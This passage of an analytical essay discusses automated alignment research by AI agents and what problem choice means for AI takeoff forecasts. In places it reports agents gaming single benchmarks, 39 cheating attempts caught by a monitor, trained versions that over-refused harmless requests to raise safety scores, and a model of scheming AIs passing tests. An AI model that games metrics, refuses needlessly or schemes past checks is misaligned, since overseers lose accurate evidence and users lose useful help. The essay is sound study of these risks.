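In August 2026 Chen and colleagues extended the approach to ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks, power seeking and hallucination. They chose widely studied failures that a deployed model might plausibly show. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, looking for ways to train the failure out of a small model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger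 model, and an attempt was disqualified if it significantly lowered the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closed 40%, 50% and 10% on three benchmarks, the geometric mean would be 27%, compared with an ordinary average of 33%. If it closed none of the third, the geometric mean would be zero. This gave the agents a reason to make progress on every benchmark instead of only the easiest one.

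The agents made progress on all ten failures. In every case, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still helped in models up to 4.7 times as large. They also did better than no training in nearly all tests with Petri, a tool that uses an AI auditor to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

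As a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. Each had published on the failure in question and had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the researchers closed 20%. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the researchers.

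The human ideas were single attempts, however, and the researchers never saw how their methods performed. The agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of the lead comes from selecting a score that was high partly by chance. Chen and colleagues accept both points and don't treat this as a direct comparison. A fairer comparison would let the researchers revise their ideas after each result.

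Excluding the GPUs, a laboratory could run the whole search for less than the cost of one human idea. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model calls, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960. In the study, a human idea took eight hours of a researcher's time, which cost $1,200.

An early trial on a much larger model also went better than the production trial in April. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But this comparison favours the agent's version, because the unfinished model had already received some alignment training and the agent had spent the 60 hours optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final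 score.

### When human ideas did not help

Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when a person chooses where they start. In 30 new runs, the agents began with a researcher's proposal. They had to implement it faithfully and then try to improve it, but could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. In another 30 runs, the agents chose their own starting point. The two groups reached similar scores.

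A separate experiment on jailbreaks compared three kinds of team, with seven runs of each. One got no human idea, one shared a single human idea, and one got a different human idea for each of its five agents. The teams with five ideas started with more variety but had lost that advantage after about 20 attempts. All three kinds of team eventually concentrated on little more than one family of methods, and the teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead.

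The August result seems to conflict with the April study, in which different starting directions helped a lot. The August result rests on many more runs, so it deserves more weight on the narrow question of whether to give agents human ideas for methods. The August agents were also newer, and they began with a survey of published methods, which may have given them the breadth that human suggestions had supplied in April. Because of that survey, every team had already read what people had written about the failure, so the experiment tested only whether adding one more human idea helped.

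Both kinds of run also started with a failure people had picked and benchmarks people had checked. The researchers proposed ways to reduce deception, but nobody asked them or the agents whether deception was the right failure to work on, or what the next model might do wrong that no benchmark covers. The finding is good evidence that agents can choose methods without help, but it doesn't show whether they can choose which failures to study. The paper was first called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Its later title, which limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, fits the evidence better.

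Other experiments in the study show why the choice of benchmarks matters. When a team worked on prompt injection (hidden instructions in a document or web page that a model reads) with only one benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark also improved their scores on it, but the average change on benchmarks they had not seen was close to zero.

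In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, 12 agents worked on ten safety problems at once. The highest-scoring version reached 48.0 but was rejected because it had started to refuse harmless requests. The best version that passed every check scored 21.6. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 had the same fault. Refusing more requests is the easiest way for a model to look safe, so Chen and colleagues had expected this and written a check for it before the run. Without that check, the agents would have delivered a less useful model with a high safety score.

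Chen and colleagues propose a way to study the choice of failures directly. A model would learn to predict what new failures will appear in the next generation of AI systems from what developers know about the current one, using past generations whose failures are already known. Agents and experts could compete by each listing 20 failures worth building tests for, and researchers would later compare the lists with the failures that had turned up. The comparison would still miss any failures that nobody had noticed.

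### Errors that pass unnoticed

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, which have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. They worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a more powerful one, or steering a body of research, including deciding which directions are worth pursuing.

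Agents trained on people's flawed judgements learn to produce work that looks right to those people, and the remaining errors will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, and that reviewers don't think to look for. Once agents design their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure could spread to every later study that optimises for that measure. In most sciences, later results expose such errors, but in alignment the result that exposes one could be the release of a dangerous model.

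They also worry about how people will combine the evidence. Suppose that a model is as likely to be scheming as not, and that agents write *n* papers, each with a test that an honest model always passes and a schemer passes half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all the tests share a mistaken assumption, in which case a schemer passes every one. The probability that a schemer passes all *n* tests is then

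*L* = 0.1 + 0.9 × (½)ⁿ,

and the probability that the model is scheming after *n* passes is *L*/(1 + *L*). After ten papers this is about 9%, and after ten thousand it is still about 9%. Automated research makes it cheap to write more papers, but in this case only a test that avoids the shared assumption would help.

The general argument is sound, but the size of the problem is less clear. The single-benchmark experiments give the argument some direct support, since the agents' scores rose while the failure itself hardly changed. Chen and colleagues noticed this only because other benchmarks for the same failure existed. Nobody could have made that check for a failure with only one benchmark, or with only the agents' own. The safety researchers in *TASTE* also agreed barely more often than chance before they discussed the proposals, so human approval would have been a poor training signal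 there.

Other evidence is more encouraging. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have needed to devise them. In the August study, an AI monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and no cheating attempt became a reported result. But we can't tell from the detected errors how many went undetected. Bowkis and colleagues also concede that people make the same kinds of error and that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to spot. The decision whether to automate depends most on whether agents' errors are harder to find than people's, which nobody has yet measured.

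They suggest an experiment that could help measure this. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with help from other agents. The organisers could also include papers with errors planted by human researchers, to compare agents with people. If reviewers caught both kinds equally often, the case against automation would be much weaker. Planted errors may be easier to find than accidental ones, though, because whoever planted them knew they were wrong.

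The argument is weakest for the work that agents do best now, such as testing whether a method reduces sycophancy in a small model. When several benchmarks, a hidden test and an outside audit all agree, a serious error in that work is unlikely to survive for long, and it would do little harm. The final judgement that a powerful new model is safe to release is where the argument is strongest, because a single mistake there could cause serious harm.

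### What a forecast can count now

A forecast that treats alignment research as one activity will overstate or understate what agents can do. The evidence supports something like this:

| Part of the work | Evidence so far | Automatable now? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding training methods for a failure with several good benchmarks | Agents beat researchers' single attempts on seven failures | Yes, if people check the results |
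| Making the methods work in the largest models | One trial with no clear gain, one close to the released model on the agent's own target | Partly |
| Designing benchmarks for newly noticed failures | Neither study tested it | No |
| Choosing which failures to study | Neither study tested it | No |
| Judging whether a new model is safe | Neither study tested it | No |

A "no" here means that forecasters shouldn't assume models have the ability yet. Models may acquire it, and agents already help people with parts of this work. But extrapolating from the top row to the bottom would be the same mistake as treating a machine's proof of a famous conjecture as evidence that it can pose one.

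Even the top row may become harder to automate. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect that some serious failures will appear only when a model has worked on its own for days, so testing each attempted fix would take long runs. Alignment could then progress more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. In a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith agreed that capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate.

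Agents that chose their own problems would probably show the streetlight effect and work on failures that benchmarks measure. Suppose these failures account for 40% of the danger from a new model, and the agents eliminate 90% of that part. The total danger falls by 36% (0.4 × 0.9), while the benchmarks show an improvement of 90%. Even eliminating these failures entirely would reduce the total danger by only 40%. A company that relied on the benchmarks might release the model sooner than it would have without the agents, and so take a larger risk.

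Automated alignment research could also worsen failures that nobody is measuring. Chen and colleagues note that consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer however someone phrases the question, can reinforce a model's existing bad tendencies. They guarded against this by tracking all ten failures at once in their larger runs, but they could not track failures that nobody had described. Cotton-Barratt raises the possibility that developers will become better at building aligned systems than at measuring alignment. Optimising the best available measures could then produce a less aligned model than following the developers' best guess about how to train it.

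Wen and colleagues hope for a different outcome, in which agents take over the well-specified problems and people spend the time they save on vaguer, riskier ones. That would direct human judgement to where it is scarcest. But it depends on people making the switch, and they may have to spend some of the saved time reading the agents' work, which came to 1,601 short papers in the August study alone.

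## Consequences for takeoff forecasts

Takeoff speed is how fast AI capabilities grow once AI does much of AI research. Forecasting it requires assumptions about who will choose the research problems and how well. Choosing takes time and holds up any work that has to wait for a decision, a delay that matters most when computing power is plentiful. The quality of the choices determines how much a company learns from the experiments it can run, so it matters most when computing power is scarce.

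### The time it takes to choose

Amdahl's law limits how much automation can speed up research while humans still choose the problems. If choosing takes 5% of a project's time and machines do the rest 100 times faster, the whole project runs about 17 times faster. Faster machines could not raise that above 20 times.

When the project runs at 17 times its old speed, choosing problems takes up 84% of its time. Making the machines another ten times faster would raise the speed-up only from 17 to 19.6, while helping people choose twice as fast would raise it to 29. The maximum speed-up also depends heavily on how much of the original work is choosing. It is 10 if choosing takes 10% of the work, and 100 if it takes 1%.

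A queue of approved projects keeps the machines running, but the time staff have to choose projects still limits how much research they can direct. Staff who used to spend 5% of their hours choosing can direct at most 20 times as much research by choosing full-time. To go further, a company would need more people who choose well, or decisions that each cover more work.

If research ran 20 times faster, a decade of work at the old pace would take six months. A forecaster can therefore assume that people make every important choice and still predict a very fast takeoff, if nothing else slows research down.

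The same arithmetic favors letting machines choose the problems, provided the company can afford to run everything they propose. If they also chose 100 times faster than people, the whole project would run 100 times faster instead of 17. The company would gain even if the machines' projects were worth only a fifth as much on average.

### When progress speeds up research

Amdahl's law describes a single speed-up. In AI research, better software can also speed up the work that produces the next improvement. A simple growth model captures this. Let *S* be the efficiency of a company's AI software and *R* its research input. Then

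growth rate of *S* = *R*^λ × *S*^(−β),

where λ measures how much extra research input speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. The returns to research are *r* = λ/β.

If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling *S* also doubles *R*, because the same chips can do twice as much AI work. The growth rate is then proportional to *S*^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if *r* is greater than 1 and slows if *r* is less than 1.

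Now suppose people keep a share 1 − *a* of the research input because they choose the problems. The Cobb-Douglas form, a common way for economists to combine two inputs, gives

*R* = *H*^(1−*a*) × *S*^*a*,

where *H* is the amount of human choice. If *H* stays constant, progress accelerates only if *a* × *r* is greater than 1.

If *r* is 1.2 and *a* is 0.8, *a* × *r* is 0.96 and progress slows down. If *a* is 0.95 instead, the product is 1.14 and progress accelerates. Progress accelerates when *a* is above about 0.83, so people could keep up to a sixth of the research input without preventing acceleration. Nobody has measured *a*, and these values are only examples. The table also assumes that β = 1 and counts the time for the first doubling of *S* as 1.

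| Human share of research input | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (*a* = 0.8) | 3% longer | 11.4 |
| 5% (*a* = 0.95) | 9% shorter | 6.7 |
| None (*a* = 1) | 13% shorter | 5.8 |
| Fixed, and machine work cannot replace it | Twice as long | 1,023 |

The last row assumes that the two inputs cannot substitute for each other, so research input depends on whichever is scarcer. The row starts at the point where the machines can do more work than people can direct. From then on, extra machine work adds nothing, and progress slows down however high *r* is.

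The first two rows differ by less than a factor of two over ten doublings, even though only one of them accelerates. The last row is about 90 times slower than the first. So the size of the human share probably matters much less than whether machine work can make up for a shortage of human choices. Machine work can do this if testing a hundred mediocre ideas does as much good as testing one excellent idea. That is plausible when each test is a five-minute training run, but much less so for a choice of research area that takes years to test.

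Computing can limit the loop in the same way. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a Cobb-Douglas model in which computing makes up about two-thirds of research input. This cuts the effective returns about threefold, to below 1. In the example above, *a* would be about a third and *a* × *r* would be 0.4. A computing shortage on that scale would slow progress far more than a 5% share of human choice would.

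Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, are more optimistic and argue that feedback could overcome the diminishing returns. According to a summary of the paper, this is partly because better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If that continues, a fixed number of chips could run more and more experiments. These efficiency gains would help less if the important experiments also had to be larger, as they would for problems that appear only in the biggest models.

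### Choosing well when experiments are scarce

Suppose a company can think of 1,000 experiments, 50 of which would teach it something important, and has enough computing to run 100. If it chooses at random, it will find about 5 of the 50. If 30% of the experiments it chooses are important ones, it will find 30. It would need to run about 600 experiments to find 30 at random, so good taste in choosing experiments has the same effect here as six times as much computing.

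If a company has only enough computing to run 100 experiments, faster coding doesn't help. If people choose the right experiment 30% of the time and machines 15%, letting the machines choose halves the number of important findings, however quickly they decide. When computing is scarce, then, a machine needs to choose about as well as the people it replaces.

The AI Futures Model, described by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025), calculates a company's research effort by multiplying its research taste by the number of experiments it can run. The model assumes that taste improves as AI gets better. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency, *S*, brings *m* doublings of taste, and β measures how much harder further gains become as *S* rises. If computing is held fixed and research effort enters the growth equation directly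 (λ = 1), the growth rate of *S* is proportional to *S*^(*m*−β). Progress can then keep accelerating through better taste alone if *m* is greater than β.

With the parameters that forecaster Eli Lifland chose, the model gave a 38% chance that this condition holds. Many simulated runs that did not meet it still reached superintelligence quickly. The median run took five years to go from full automation of coding to superintelligence.

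In forecasts based on Amdahl's law, problem choice is therefore a small delay that people add to the loop, whereas in the AI Futures Model it is one of the few things that can keep improving when computing power stops growing. Someone who thinks machines cannot acquire taste should set *m* close to zero, and the loop then slows down unless it gets more computing power.

Taste also has a limit in the example. A perfect chooser would find all 50 important experiments, ten times as many as a random one, and the company would then need a new question to continue. A takeoff model that treats taste as one quantity can fail to capture this limit, because an AI system might become excellent at choosing experiments while remaining poor at choosing questions. Current tests suggest this pattern, since AI models have improved much more clearly at using a budget of experiments than at judging research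 proposals.

### How the forecasts treat taste

In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, AI automates coding before it automates taste. For some months after that, the best human researchers still contribute taste and planning. But the scenario goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027, as Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) explain in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

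A February estimate put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a July update raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The measurements cover the period before the takeoff, so they can't show whether acquiring taste would take months or years.

The AI Futures Model treats automating research taste as a separate stage between automating coding and the intelligence explosion. It uses AI's rate of improvement on various other measures to estimate how fast AI's research taste will improve. This is a reasonable way to fill a gap in the data, but it assumes that taste improves like other skills. If taste improves more slowly than the skills people can measure, the model will predict too fast a takeoff.

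The project's updates during 2026 relied mostly on evidence about coding. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The Automated Coder milestone is reached when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. All four reasons they gave for the change concerned coding ability and how quickly it was growing.

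In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added a method based on how much AI speeds up engineers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They subtract 1 from the speed-up, estimate how often the remainder doubles, and extrapolate. An engineer working 1.5 times as fast has a remainder of 0.5, so two doublings would give a speed-up of 3. This method measures the benefit to working engineers more directly than a benchmark does, but it is still about coding.

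The November update made the largest change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of reaching it before 2029.

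A company could hardly make that trade if its automated researchers chose problems badly, so this milestone includes research taste. The evidence behind the change is an estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models while its human researchers still choose what to work on, so it does not measure the models' taste. To apply that estimate to the milestone, the forecast assumes that taste will improve along with the models' other abilities.

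Eth and Davidson ask what would follow if AI automated AI research. They assume that machines would by then already be choosing problems well enough, so they don't address whether research would stall without humans choosing them. Davidson and Houlden (2025) start from the same assumption in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They model the initial speed-up from full automation, the returns to further research, and the distance to the limits of efficiency, and estimate a 60% chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of recent progress into one.

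That 60% is conditional on full automation. The overall probability is 60% times the chance that machines learn to choose research problems, plus the chance of a similarly fast takeoff in which people keep choosing them. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) also considers feedback through better chip technology and greater chip production. More chips would ease the shortage of experiments, though building chips takes longer than changing software.

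In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to a later step in the November forecast. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. Tadepalli replies that faster AI research is evidence about automating that research, not about how easily the result would extend to other fields. People who expect slow progress, such as Reed, often say that collecting data outside AI research will be the bottleneck, and Anthropic's pace has little bearing on that claim.

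### What OpenAI's agents do

*OpenAI's Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how people and agents divided the work inside the company. By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. In January, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August, they also did much more technical support and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what they wrote. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided when to scale up a system.

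The planning figure probably understates the agents' role in planning, because a decision takes few words. An agent could write ten thousand lines of code and then settle a project's direction in one sentence. The company's own description of who sets priorities is better evidence that people still choose the problems.

Over the previous six months, people had also stepped in at least once during more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a larger share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, as Amdahl's law predicts. Some bottlenecks have already eased. Several teams that held office hours to help with faulty experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

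Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company's computing had also grown, so agents may not account for all of the increase. OpenAI says that computing may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. It seems to have been scarce already that month. When new security rules cut the computing that went to the company's Astra models by 59% in a week, increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, although the figures don't show how valuable those experiments were.

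OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, reports that in October agents completed without help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed 75% of the time at writing the code that serves models, but succeeded far more often at checking training runs. The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, about four times the August figure. OpenAI still called humans "central to AI development."

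These numbers show rapid growth in the use of agents and a rise in their success, but they do not measure how much faster the company's AI is improving. An organisation could use four times as many agents and improve its models only slightly faster if the additional experiments were less valuable or the agents spent much of their time correcting each other.

### Measured speed-ups at Google and Anthropic

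Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement (here, AI helping people build its successors) as a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible. AI could be contributing a lot while other sources of progress become harder to find, which would leave the total rate unchanged. AI's contribution might also have grown since the company collected the October data.

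Anthropic's figures suggest a larger effect. Staff of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at the company with access to internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate on an index of benchmark scores, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

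METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration came from AI. Measured in doublings, 80% of one doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues use the same figure, which puts Anthropic five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Tadepalli thinks extra computing for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration, in which case AI explains less of it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the assessment found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but notes that the analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted parts. Outsiders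 therefore can't check whether or how METR considered the choice of problems as a possible bottleneck.

The observed speed-up is too small to show whether human choices will limit the pace of research, and a company could double its pace without finding out. Lifland and colleagues attribute a speed-up of 1.7 to AI, which would be possible even if people kept half of all the work. If people only choose the problems, and choosing is 5% of the work, Amdahl's law allows a speed-up of up to 20, about 12 times as large.

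Claims about individual productivity need similar care. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more*, a LessWrong post, compares Anthropic's apparent claim of a fourfold gain with a low-confidence guess that AI makes research labour about 1.55 times as fast. Both figures could be roughly right. If staff do half of their work four times as fast and the rest at the old speed, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 1.6.

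Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The extrapolation starts from Anthropic's measure of how much research Claude "leads". People still make the high-level request in research counted this way, so the share could reach 100% even if Claude never chose a research problem.

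### Longer tasks with a goal supplied

Takeoff forecasts often use METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. It was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November 2026 that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

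If that rate continued, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours after log₂(2,000/27) ≈ 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months. A model with that horizon could carry out a very large project, but someone would still have to supply it. The tests give the model a task and a way to tell whether it has succeeded, so even a very long horizon would not show that the model can decide what is worth a year of work.

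METR also tested models on tasks that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models were also asked to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Designing an evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring, so it is closer to problem choice than most coding tasks. This result suggests that time horizons overstate how near AI is to doing research without direction, though it comes from one kind of task and one group of judges.

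In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of the real research tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. For the same models, estimates based on METR's horizons are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google figure, even though people had already chosen the tasks. A September estimate for the strongest models is 26.7 hours, 133 times the OpenAI figure, so the OpenAI figure would be about 12 minutes.

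The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Researchers may give agents tasks that nobody could complete, a criticism that Naam discusses. They will also tend to try harder tasks as the agents improve. But unclear instructions and impossible tasks are a normal part of research, so a forecast should allow for them. Someone who recognizes that a task is impossible and replaces it with a better one is also choosing a problem. Benchmarks leave this work out because someone has already checked their tasks.

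### The pace each view predicts

If loops stall without human direction, the pace will eventually depend on how much research people can direct. Progress could still speed up a lot first. If people choose the problems and this is 5% of the work, doubling the machines' speed from 1.8 to 3.6 times that of people raises the total speed-up from about 1.7 to 3.2, but doubling it from 19 to 38 raises the total only from 10 to 13. On this view, each improvement in agents will help less than the last, and researchers will spend a growing share of their time choosing and reviewing.

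A company that removed people at that point would at first seem to escape the limit. Its backlog of ideas could last for years, as mathematicians' backlog might, and its internal scores could rise faster than before. Gains on outside tests would slow later, as the loop used up the good questions or drifted towards worthless ones. A few months of rapid progress without people would therefore be weak evidence that people were unnecessary.

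If taste is a skill like any other, agents should take over more of the planning and need fewer interventions on tasks of the same length. Progress could also keep accelerating without more computing power, because each generation of agents would waste fewer experiments than the last. The November forecast from the AI Futures Project depends on this view. The forecast allows for a delay between automating coding and automating taste, but the longer the delay, the harder it is to defend predicting a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

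On the third view, choosing problems is a small share of the work and people can keep doing it, so progress should be rapid even if models never become good at choosing. Computing power would probably become the main limit before human attention did. Progress should speed up when a company gets more chips or needs less computing power per experiment, while hiring additional senior researchers should make little difference.

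Existing data fit all three, because people still choose the problems at every company that has published figures. To tell them apart, a company could give two groups of agents the same computing power for six months, have people choose the problems for only one group, and compare the results on tests that neither group had seen. It would need several pairs of groups, since one lucky idea could decide a single comparison. It should also vary the amount of computing power, because a group that chooses badly might fall far behind only when experiments are scarce.
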